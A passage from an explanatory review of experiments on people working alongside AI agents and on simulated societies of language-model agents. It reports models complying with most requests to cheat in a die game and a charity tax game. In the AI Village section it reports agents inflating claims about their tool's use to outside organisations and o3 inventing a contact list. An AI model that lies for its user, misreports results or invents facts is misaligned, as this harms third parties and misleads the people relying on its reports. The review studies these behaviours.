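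$$100 - c_i + \frac{1.5}{4}\sum_j c_j$$

A contributed token returns 0.375 to the player who gives it but 1.5 to the group. Everyone gets 150 if all four contribute everything and 100 if nobody contributes. Participants believed the fourth player was human in half of the groups and knew it was an AI in the other half. The bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average.

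Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 whatever the label. The estimated difference between the AI and human labels was −0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95. Participants gave about as much to groups with an AI even though they had some reason to give less. In those groups, a quarter of the returns went to a player that presumably had no use for them, so a token was worth 1.125 to the three people together instead of 1.5. Participants responded mainly to the group's contributions in the previous round and to their own past contributions. The label also showed no effect in a prisoner's dilemma played afterwards.

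The most likely explanation is that players saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the machine had done. Whether the bot gave everything or nothing also made no detectable difference, which suggests that one player in four was hard to notice however it was labelled. Having two other humans in the group may also have kept participants generous. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with work by Makovi and colleagues, who found a machine penalty among people who believed that all their partners were machines. In that experiment, a combination of rewards and punishments between players eliminated the machine penalty, but punishment alone did not.

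The result is also less precise than it looks, because the 236 participants were in about 80 groups, and the main statistical model allows for differences between individuals but not for the influence of the three people in a group on one another. Mutzner and colleagues didn't register the equivalence test in advance, and 44 participants doubted what the researchers had told them about the group, although excluding these participants did not change the conclusion. Together, these studies suggest that disclosure lowers cooperation most when people can see what the machine does and respond to it directly, but nobody seems to have varied that visibility within a single experiment.

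### Agreeing on a description

The machines in these games only chose numbers or colours. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a group's shared language when language models join the conversation. In each of 40 rounds, the players formed random pairs and both described the same abstract shape, a tangram made of triangles and other pieces. Each then saw the partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Nobody supplied a vocabulary, so any common description had to spread from pair to pair. Players didn't know whether a partner was a person or an agent running on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an openly available model that handles images.

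Chen and colleagues measured consensus by the average similarity in meaning of the players' descriptions in the final round.

| Share of agents | Consensus | Change from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 50% | about 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 0.725 | about +4% |

A few agents seemed to help the people agree, larger minorities hindered agreement, and a large majority of agents restored it, but on a different kind of description. With few agents, the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with 75% agents they listed triangles and squares. The share of expressions that compared the shape to an animal or object fell from 80% to 5%, and descriptions of an action or scene disappeared. Earlier research on this kind of task found that compact comparisons to familiar things serve people better over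 time than lists of parts, so the agents' language was probably worse for the people who ended up using it.

The agents influenced the wording more than their numbers would suggest. When they were a third of the players, they contributed 61% of the words in the final vocabulary. They took longer to affect the underlying ideas, but when they were 75% of the players, they accounted for all of them. Chen and colleagues give two explanations. Copies of one model describe a shape in similar ways from the start, whereas people's descriptions initially differ widely. The agents also changed their descriptions less over the 40 rounds, so people did most of the adjusting. People were at first reluctant to adopt expressions from partners they took to be machines, but they began using them as those expressions became common.

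In groups where one-third of the members were agents, Chen and colleagues told some agents to adopt more of their partners' language and others to stick to their own. The stubborn agents reduced consensus by a further 9.6%, but their influence on ideas relative to their influence on words roughly doubled. The accommodating agents left consensus about the same and had much less influence on ideas. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter version raised consensus from 0.534 to 0.725, so the more capable model made it harder for the group to agree, at least at that proportion of agents.

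The three patterns deserve some caution. The apparent benefit of a few agents rests on the 12.5% condition, which included only three agents, implying 24 players in total. Agreement is a property of a whole group, so the number of groups matters more than the number of players, and 24 players can't form many groups. Some of the recovery at 75% may also occur because the agents started out alike. In a group of 24 with 18 agents, more than half of all possible pairs consist of two agents. The evidence for the change in content is stronger, because people moved towards the agents' language significantly more than agents moved towards theirs at every proportion from one-third upwards. The experiment used only one shape and one family of models.

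### Making advertisements together

The description game paid people to agree, but in most work a team also has to produce something. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The teams made 11,024 ads. Independent raters judged the ads, and Ju also ran ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 5 million times.

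Teams with an AI agent produced 50% more ads per person than all-human teams and wrote better text, but the all-human teams produced better images. With real audiences, better text brought more clicks and longer viewing, and better images lowered the cost of each click. People working with an agent delegated more and talked more about the task, while in the all-human teams personal conversation improved productivity. Output was counted per person, so if the teams were pairs, two people together still made more ads than one person with an agent.

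The ads from teams with an agent were also more alike. This fits the description game, where copies of one model led a group towards the same wording. An advertiser who gets better text may not care that it resembles everyone else's, but the loss of variety affects the whole market. Ju's result is stronger evidence of this loss than the consensus experiment because it comes from a large sample and partly from real customers.

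More output doesn't prove that people and AI perform better together than either does alone. Yasseri and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combinations showed losses in decision tasks and greater gains in content creation, the kind of work Ju studied.

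### Cheating through a machine

People who hand a task to a machine may ask it to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a standard measure of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die, reported each result and received one US cent per point. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

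In one study, 597 participants either reported die rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report them. Some wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if it's a 3, report a 3". Others picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who picked training examples and 15% of those who set the dial. In a repeat with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, those who delegated behaved almost the same as delegators in the first study.

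Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how wrong each way of instructing the machine feels. Someone who writes "if it's a 3, report a 6" has clearly ordered a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine lie without telling it to. The dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. A person who set it at random would count as honest only 14% of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared average reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

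In another study, 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, both for a human agent and for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In a similar study that used a tax game, participants declared income they had earned, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Participants in the tax game asked for slightly more cheating from machines. Their instructions implied declaring 83% of the income on average for machines, compared with 85% for human agents. Across the two studies, human agents who were asked to cheat as much as possible complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 95% of such requests in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

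A model that lies on request does what its principal wants, so it would score high on individual alignment even though the Red Cross loses the money. Human agents who disobeyed protected people outside the relationship, but a delegation game that counts only the principals' payoffs leaves out that protection. In the die game, reminders about honesty restored little of this protection. Three of the four models still usually cheated unless the researchers added an outright ban on misreporting to the end of the user's own message. GPT-4, the oldest, responded to every kind of reminder. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may be wrong for current models. The effect of vague instructions on people is less likely to have changed.

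Delegation can also encourage generous choices, as Fernández Domingos and colleagues found in a collective risk dilemma, where a group must put enough into a common fund to avert a loss that would hit everyone. This result may differ from the die-reporting one because a user can hide a lie behind a vague instruction to a die-reporting program, whereas an agent in the risk game acts on its user's choice about how much to contribute. The design of the instructions seems to matter more than whether a machine carries them out.

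### Learning a machine's bias

People also learn from machines and pick up their mistakes. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 participants saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

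The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. If a network can't find a reliable pattern, it can still improve its score by favouring the more common answer. In a check with random labels, of which 53% were "more sad", the network gave that answer every time. With accurate labels and the same imbalance, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

New participants then judged further arrays, saw the network's answer to each and could change their own. Over 300 trials, the answers they gave before seeing the network's became more biased too. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.9% at baseline to an average of 56.3%, and reached 61.4% in the last block. Among participants who saw other people's answers instead, the share didn't change significantly. To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their label, Glickman and Sharot ran two more groups of 50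 people, who were misinformed about whether the answers came from a person or an AI.

| Answers came from | Participants believed they came from | Rise in "more sad" answers (percentage points) | Changed answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Network | A person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | A person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

Both the biased content and the AI label contributed, but the label had a much stronger effect on whether people gave way in a disagreement. People who may be less generous towards a machine can therefore still trust its judgement more than a person's. Telling people that their partner is a machine could reduce cooperation in one setting and increase deference in another.

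The same process can help people. In an experiment with 120 participants who estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. A biased algorithm raised their estimates by a similar relative amount, but participants thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one.

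Glickman and Sharot also used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants looked at photographs of six people and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing the generated pictures, they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

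The face experiment contains only one turn of what Glickman and Sharot call a feedback loop. They didn't train a second network on answers from the people the first one had biased. Whether the bias would keep growing would depend on how noisy those answers were and how much unbiased data the second network was given. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts in people.

### Changes in how people treat one another

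A machine can alter relations between people even when it helps only one of them. In an experiment by Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis in 2023, pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate repeatedly. Yasseri and colleagues report that automatic steering assistance made the drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, and that the effect persisted after the researchers switched the assistance off. Giving way is normally a favour that the other driver can repay. If software avoids the collision, giving way is less of a favour, and the drivers may not develop the habit of returning it. Testing the software without pairs of drivers would not have revealed this effect.

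Other effects between people are beneficial. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which socially expressive robots improved conversation among the human members of a team, and others in which artificial agents reduced people's favouritism towards their own group. Tsvetkova and colleagues found similar indirect effects in markets, where the presence of trading algorithms made human traders behave more rationally and reduced price bubbles. In online auctions, however, inexperienced bidders who lost to programs that bid at the last moment were less likely to come back.

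These two reviews, which share one author, cover different machines and methods. Both report that people cooperate less with partners they know to be machines, and both find changes in how people treat one another. Far more experiments have studied the first effect, the machine penalty, and their results don't all agree. The indirect effects on how people treat one another vary so much with the setting that a machine's presence alone doesn't predict their direction. Yasseri and colleagues also distinguish an effect that outlasts one encounter from a lasting social norm, which would require shared expectations and reinforcement over many encounters. They say the proposal that habits learned with chatbots will spread into human relationships still needs long-term evidence.

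### Small stakes, short games and simple bots

The sums in most of these experiments are tiny. In the die game, a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying. In Mutzner and colleagues' game, 1,500 tokens were worth £1, so a person who contributed everything in a round instead of nothing gave up about 4 pence. With a month's salary at stake, people might be more careful or more tempted. Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in the die game predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling, which is some evidence that people show their real tendencies even when the stakes are small. The size of an effect might still be different in a bank or a tax office.

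The games are also short. Participants spent an average of 17 minutes on Mutzner and colleagues' whole study, and the 40 rounds of the description game were played by strangers. People who work with an agent for a year can learn its weaknesses, stop noticing it or come to depend on it. Yasseri and colleagues therefore call for studies that follow groups over time. They also want more studies with several people and several machines, since much of the existing work pairs one person with one system. Some studies are also very small. The prisoner's dilemma experiment in *When Trust Collides* (2025) had 30 participants, 23 of whom used language-model applications almost every day.

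Simple bots have an advantage, because the researcher knows exactly what they did. A bot that contributes 100 tokens in every round allows a clean comparison. But it can't make promises, flatter, threaten or notice that one player is easier to exploit than another. The agents in the description game could adapt their wording, but they had nothing to gain at the other players' expense. The evidence is therefore weakest for capable agents that bargain on behalf of someone else, as the agents in Project Deal did.

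## Simulated societies of AI agents

Recruiting several hundred people for an experiment takes time and money, and people who repeat it remember the earlier runs. Language-model agents can restart without those memories and play the same game thousands of times, so researchers now build whole groups of them. Some researchers want to know how AI agents will treat one another once they are widely used. Others use the agents as cheap substitutes for people, which needs much more justification.

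### How a simulation works

Each agent in a simulated society has a language model, a persona (a written description of who the agent is) and a memory of what has happened. An environment, usually ordinary software, determines the effects of the agents' actions. This cycle repeats over many rounds, and the researchers then measure the result for the whole group.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public goods game with three agents. In each round, the software gives every agent a prompt containing the rules, everyone's earlier choices and payoffs, and sometimes a personality. The model replies in ordinary text. The software reduces each reply to "contribute" or "keep", then calculates the payoffs, adds them to the record and starts the next round. Huynh and colleagues ran each version ten times because a model can answer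 the same prompt differently.

The best-known early example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that Park and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that every agent started with a backstory setting out its occupation, relationships and goals. *Infected Smallville* (2025), which reuses the town to study the threat of disease, describes a repeating cycle in which an agent stores its experiences, draws broader conclusions from them, plans its day and acts, and its actions become new memories. In the original town, news of a party spread as agents invited one another and arranged to attend.

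Two other projects shaped the method. In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, agents describe their actions in words and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a shared resource that they can exhaust. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models consistently exhausted the resource despite good intentions.

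### Rewards and punishments

Agents in GovSim could not spend their own resources on enforcing cooperation, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a human experiment in which participants could. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined one of two institutions, received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into that institution's pot. The software multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it among the institution's members. In one institution, members could then use another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. Each agent earned 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

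The table shows some of the results next to those of the human experiment, which Gürerk and colleagues published in 2006. A free rider is a player who contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
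| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the four conventional models tested, and o1-mini's groups eventually stopped contributing. In its written explanations, o1-mini called free-riding the best strategy when nobody could punish it.

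The title *Corrupted by Reasoning* overstates these results. At low and medium effort, o3-mini rarely free-rode and mostly gave a fixed amount, around half its tokens, whatever the others did. Two of the three models with many free riders played only one game each. All five were early OpenAI reasoning models, which the researchers ran between January and March 2025. A study by Li and Shirado, cited in Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), gives the title some support, because reasoning models also free-rode more in that study.

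High contributions didn't guarantee high payoffs either. Llama's agents contributed five tokens more than GPT-4o's but earned slightly less per round (46.8 compared with 48.1). Their contributions alone would have given them about 51. Punishment probably explains the gap, because every punishment token destroyed four tokens (the one spent and the three taken away), whereas a reward only moved a token from one agent to another.

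### Hundreds of agents

Calling a language model for every move becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore had each model write its strategies in advance. They prompted the models for either collective or selfish strategies, much as a user might give an assistant a general instruction. The model described each strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which a developer could inspect before use. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini together produced 9,216 programs.

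The programs played three games of 20 rounds in groups of up to 256. They could only cooperate or defect, couldn't communicate, and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. In one game, players harvested a shared resource that regrew if they left enough of it. Gemini's programs did well in this game in every group of four, whatever mixture of instructions they had received. In groups of 64, however, even the collective programs achieved only half of the possible welfare, which a test with four agents would not have shown.

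Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and instruction. Each user $i$ compared payoffs with a random user $j$ and copied that user's choice with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two users' payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. A user therefore copied an equally successful one half of the time, and a much more successful one up to 73% of the time. The table gives the results near the end of 2,000 rounds of copying, with 0% as the lowest possible welfare and 100% as the highest.

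| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. In the public goods game, selfish play was also more tempting in larger groups, because the pot doubled however many players shared it. Each unit contributed returned 0.5 units to its contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

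No people took part, and the simulated users cared only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues point out that real users may be loyal to a brand or find it costly to switch. The collapse in large groups is therefore better read as evidence of a danger than as a prediction of what real users will do.

### Planted cooperators

Punishment is costly, so Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tried adding players who always cooperate. In each of ten rounds, ten players chose what share of their wealth to put into a pot, which the software tripled and divided equally. The researchers included zero, one or two simple bots that always gave everything, and the other players were language-model agents. They also varied the model, whether agents saw individual contributions or only the average, and whether agents knew when the game would end. They ran 108 sessions, three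 for each of the 36 combinations.

Without bots, contributions started at about 55% of wealth and fell by roughly 3 percentage points per round. With one bot, they almost stopped falling, and with two, they rose slightly. Showing individual contributions helped about as much as adding one bot.

Hu and colleagues also asked the agents to predict what the others would give. In groups with bots, agents gave less relative to their own predictions, which the researchers interpret as strategic free-riding. Much of this may be arithmetic. Suppose eight agents give 55% each and two bots give everything. For any one agent, the other nine players give 65% on average, so the agent falls 10 points short of them without having changed its behaviour. In groups with two bots, agents underestimated the others by 5 points and gave 4 points less than they predicted, so the reported shifts add up to about 9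 points.

After the tenth round, each agent played once more with nine supposed strangers and no bots. Overall, earlier experience with bots had no significant effect on what agents gave. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous, while GPT-4.1 gave very little unless it had previously played with two bots in a group where contributions were public. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it. But the game never changed the underlying models, and the agents kept only a summary of their beliefs for the final round, so the test could detect a norm only if it was in that summary.

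### The AI Village

Unlike all these games, the AI Village has no fixed rules or short list of possible moves. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, gives each agent its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat, then sets a goal such as raising money for charity. Between April and December 2025, it gave 16 goals to 19 models from several companies. The Village began with four agents running for two hours a day. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, later counted 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

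*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of running the Village at about $50,000 a year and describes the human role as setting up the project. But people were also active in the chat in the early months, when the agents raised $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people together for an event in a park. After the operators closed the chat to humans, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment of their own design, although it lacked a control group. Even then, the Village was partly a mixed system of humans and agents, because its viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers.

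Kozobarich traces many of the agents' mistakes to how their memory works. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and it summarises the file when it becomes too long. This process tends to preserve conclusions without the doubts attached to them. In one case, agents built an online tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to the charity Heifer International. Heifer sent a polite and probably automatic rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's staff were using it to check more than 100 million people.

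Working in a group often didn't help. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents accepted that it existed, and they lost more than eight hours as a result. In a few trials, the operators gave one of the Village's goals to an agent working alone, and that agent was usually about as effective as the whole group.

The operators call these events existence proofs, meaning that the events show what can happen but not how often or why. The Village has only one copy of each model, with one history. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place, and its memory filled with reports of faulty software. Nobody knows whether a fresh copy would also have come to blame the software. The agents of late 2025 were clearly more reliable than the early ones, but the operators had also changed the number of agents, the daily hours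 and the guidance during the year, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

Researchers can also run experiments on long-lived populations. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) reviews several, including TerraLingua, a world where agents have limited resources and finite lifespans. In one version, Kozobarich reports, researchers encouraged the agents to be more creative. The agents produced more written artefacts but spent less effort gathering resources, and their society became less stable.

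### Can agents stand in for people?

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment with LLM agents in place of the people. In the original, people in a network repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing, and if both defected, neither scored. The experiment used two networks, a regular grid with 625 positions and an uneven network with 604 positions that had between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Theory suggested that people would cooperate more in the uneven network, but their cooperation settled at similar levels in both.

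The agents received the same information and payoffs. The prompts called the two choices green and brown so that a model would be less likely to recognise the game from its training data. Nine openly available models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its results were closest to the human ones.

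The chosen model matched human behaviour fairly well at group level. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and the two networks again gave similar results. The agents matched this overall trend better than the changes from round to round. The table compares individual cooperation rates, the share of rounds in which a player cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation in percentage points.

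| Network | People: average | People: spread | Agents: average | Agents: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

On the grid, people differed widely in how much they cooperated, but the agents differed little. Giving the agents different personas or making the models' answers more random had little effect on this. The exception was the fixed uneven network, where agents varied nearly as much as people. This may be because agents with 2 neighbours were in a very different situation from agents with 16, in which case the variety came from their positions rather than from differences of character.

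Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also calculated how far, on average, the agents' cooperation rates would have to move to match the people's, and did the same for imaginary players who cooperated at random at the average human rate. In the fixed uneven network, the distance was 9.1 percentage points for the agents and 7.4 for the random players. This comparison slightly favours the random players, because they were given the correct average. The agents' average was 9.1 points too low, which accounts for their entire distance. On the grid with changing neighbours, the distances were 13.6 points for the agents and 12.5 for the random players. The agents' average differed from the people's by only 5.4 points there, so most of their error came from their cooperation rates being too similar to one another.

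The agents failed most clearly in how they responded to their neighbours. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round, with one line for people who had just cooperated and another for those who had just defected. The agents often reacted more sharply. On the fixed grid, agents that had just cooperated typically differed from the human pattern by 40 percentage points, and for agents that had just defected, the slope had the opposite sign to the human one. A planner who used these agents to test whether cooperative neighbours lead defectors to cooperate again could therefore get the wrong answer, even though the overall level of cooperation looks about right.

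Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the error from 40 points to about 26. Some people in the original experiment may also have played at random. But the remaining agents still didn't respond as people do.

The rewards and punishments in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game show a similar mismatch. Llama agents contributed about as much as people, and nearly all joined the institution that allowed sanctions. But the agents rarely punished, while people punished more often than they rewarded, a difference that the average contribution does not show.

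### Players with a fixed depth of reasoning

Teo offers an explanation for why agents are too alike. In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who doesn't think strategically might pick around 50. Someone who expects the others to do that picks 33, and someone who expects 33 picks 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. Economists call the number of steps of reasoning a player's level. People's first guesses average about 37, but the players are at a mixture of levels.

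Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. Each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, widened the clusters but didn't produce a mixture of reasoning levels. Larger models reasoned more deeply, with some exceptions. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, picked 44.44 at every temperature, a number that doesn't match any of the usual levels.

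The models also seemed to contribute about the same amount throughout a game. In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, but the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. When Teo told the largest model how much the others would give, it adjusted its contribution about as strongly as cooperative people do. It also gave more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost never gave less in a known final round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a response suited to the type of game and don't work out a new one as play goes on.

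This working draft by one author covers one family of fairly small models, and the fixed level may not hold for stronger ones. Hu and colleagues saw contributions decline in groups of agents without bots. Teo also cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models defected in the last round of a finite game. Stronger models aren't necessarily more like people, though. In a study by Alekseenko and colleagues, which Teo also cites, frontier models guessed about 18 in beauty contests where people guessed about 37. A model can therefore differ from people by reasoning too little or too much. Combining models with different settings brought the variety of choices closer to the human level, but a researcher would need human data to choose the mixture.

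### Predicting people and studying AI agents

The evidence a simulation needs depends on its purpose. Predicting people requires human data about the behaviour in question. A good match with past averages may be enough to forecast average cooperation under nearly the same conditions. Predicting how people would respond to a new rule is harder, because the agents have to respond to incentives and to one another as people do. The human data used to test the model should be separate from the data used to choose it, since one of nine models will always fit best. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose their model by its fit on the fixed grid, so its results in the other three conditions are the fairer test.

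Researchers who study AI agents for their own sake, as Anthropic did in its 2026 experiments on pricing, conflicting tasks and conformity, don't need the agents to resemble people. Free-riding by o1-mini matters to anyone who plans to use the model, whether or not people free-ride too. These researchers do need evidence that the simulated agents behave like the ones in actual use, with the same models, instructions, tools and memory. Small differences in the setup can change behaviour a great deal. Huynh and colleagues ran their games in English and Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did. Cooperation also changed when they multiplied every payoff by the same number, which doesn't alter the strategic problem. Findings also go out of date with each new generation of models, so developers would have to repeat the tests.

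Agents may also behave differently if they think they are being tested. By late 2025, agents in the AI Village often assumed that they were in training or under evaluation, even though agents there were emailing real people. Gemini 3 Pro described the date as part of a simulation.

A simulated mixed system has to meet both standards, because some of its agents play people and others play AI assistants. Simulating the assistants accurately won't help much if the simulated people don't respond to them as real people would. Hu and colleagues' bots changed how cooperation developed among AI agents, but in Mutzner and colleagues' game, where three people played with one bot, a bot that gave everything made no detectable difference. The games differed in other ways too, so they can't be compared directly, but someone relying on the simulation would probably have expected the bot to help. Simulations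 are more useful for finding conditions worth testing with people, for instance by running hundreds of versions of a game and picking out the few in which cooperation collapses.

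## Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by whether the agents have the same goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate where others need them to compete or act independently.

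Having the same goal is a strict condition. Two runners who both want first prize have different goals, because only one of them can win it. Even teammates usually differ a little, since each may want to score the winning point. AI agents can meet the condition more easily, because one person can give the same instruction to many copies of an agent.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which are ways in which these failures can come about.

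| Risk factor | How it can lead to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, which leaves room for deception and misunderstanding |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their connections transforms the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of which agents to use, favours bad behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops and become unpredictable |
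| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would benefit them all |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a group with new goals or abilities |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents allow new kinds of attack and have new weaknesses |

Most of these factors can contribute to more than one failure mode, and several can act one after another. For example, missing information might start a dispute, rapid reactions might escalate it, and a lack of trust might then prevent a settlement.

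### Miscoordination

Suppose an ambulance comes up behind two self-driving cars, and both must pull over to the same side to let it through. In this invented payoff table, each car gets 1 if the road is clear and 0 if it isn't.

| | Second car moves left | Second car moves right |
|---|---|---|
| First car moves left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First car moves right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both cars moving left is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both moving right. Neither is better, so a car can't work out the correct side without knowing what the other car will do. If both choose at random, they block the ambulance half the time. If they follow different conventions, they block it every time.

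Hammond and colleagues tested a version of this using only language models. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described each traffic scene to them. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The experiment used conventions chosen to clash, and the models are several generations old, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often real cars would fail. But each model had learned a rule that works well in its own country, so testing it there would not have revealed the problem.

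When all the agents want the same thing, a single message can prevent miscoordination. One agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating, except where there is no time to communicate or doing so takes too many resources.

The agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) coordinated badly even though they could talk as much as they liked. Groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game, with no people working alongside them. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. To change the shared version of the game, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposal that somebody then merges or rejects.

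The two oldest models tested, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a much smaller share of their pull requests as the groups grew. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both merged very few. The proposals often contradicted one another, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely by avoiding one another's files.

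Anthropic measured this separation with a score for code sharing. If $p_f$ is the fraction of file $f$ that an agent wrote, its score is

$$\frac{\sum_f p_f\,(1-p_f)}{\sum_f p_f}$$

An agent that writes all of one file and a tenth of another gets a code-sharing score of about 0.08, while one that writes half of each gets 0.5. An agent therefore can't score high by working mainly on its own files and making tiny edits to others'. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, had both a high share of merged work and a relatively high code-sharing score.

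Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview appear to have learned to cooperate if we look only at the share of merged work. Keeping to separate files isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since human programmers often divide up work to avoid getting in each other's way. Neither measure reflects the quality of the games, which was poor for every model. The games ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling controls and were very hard to learn.

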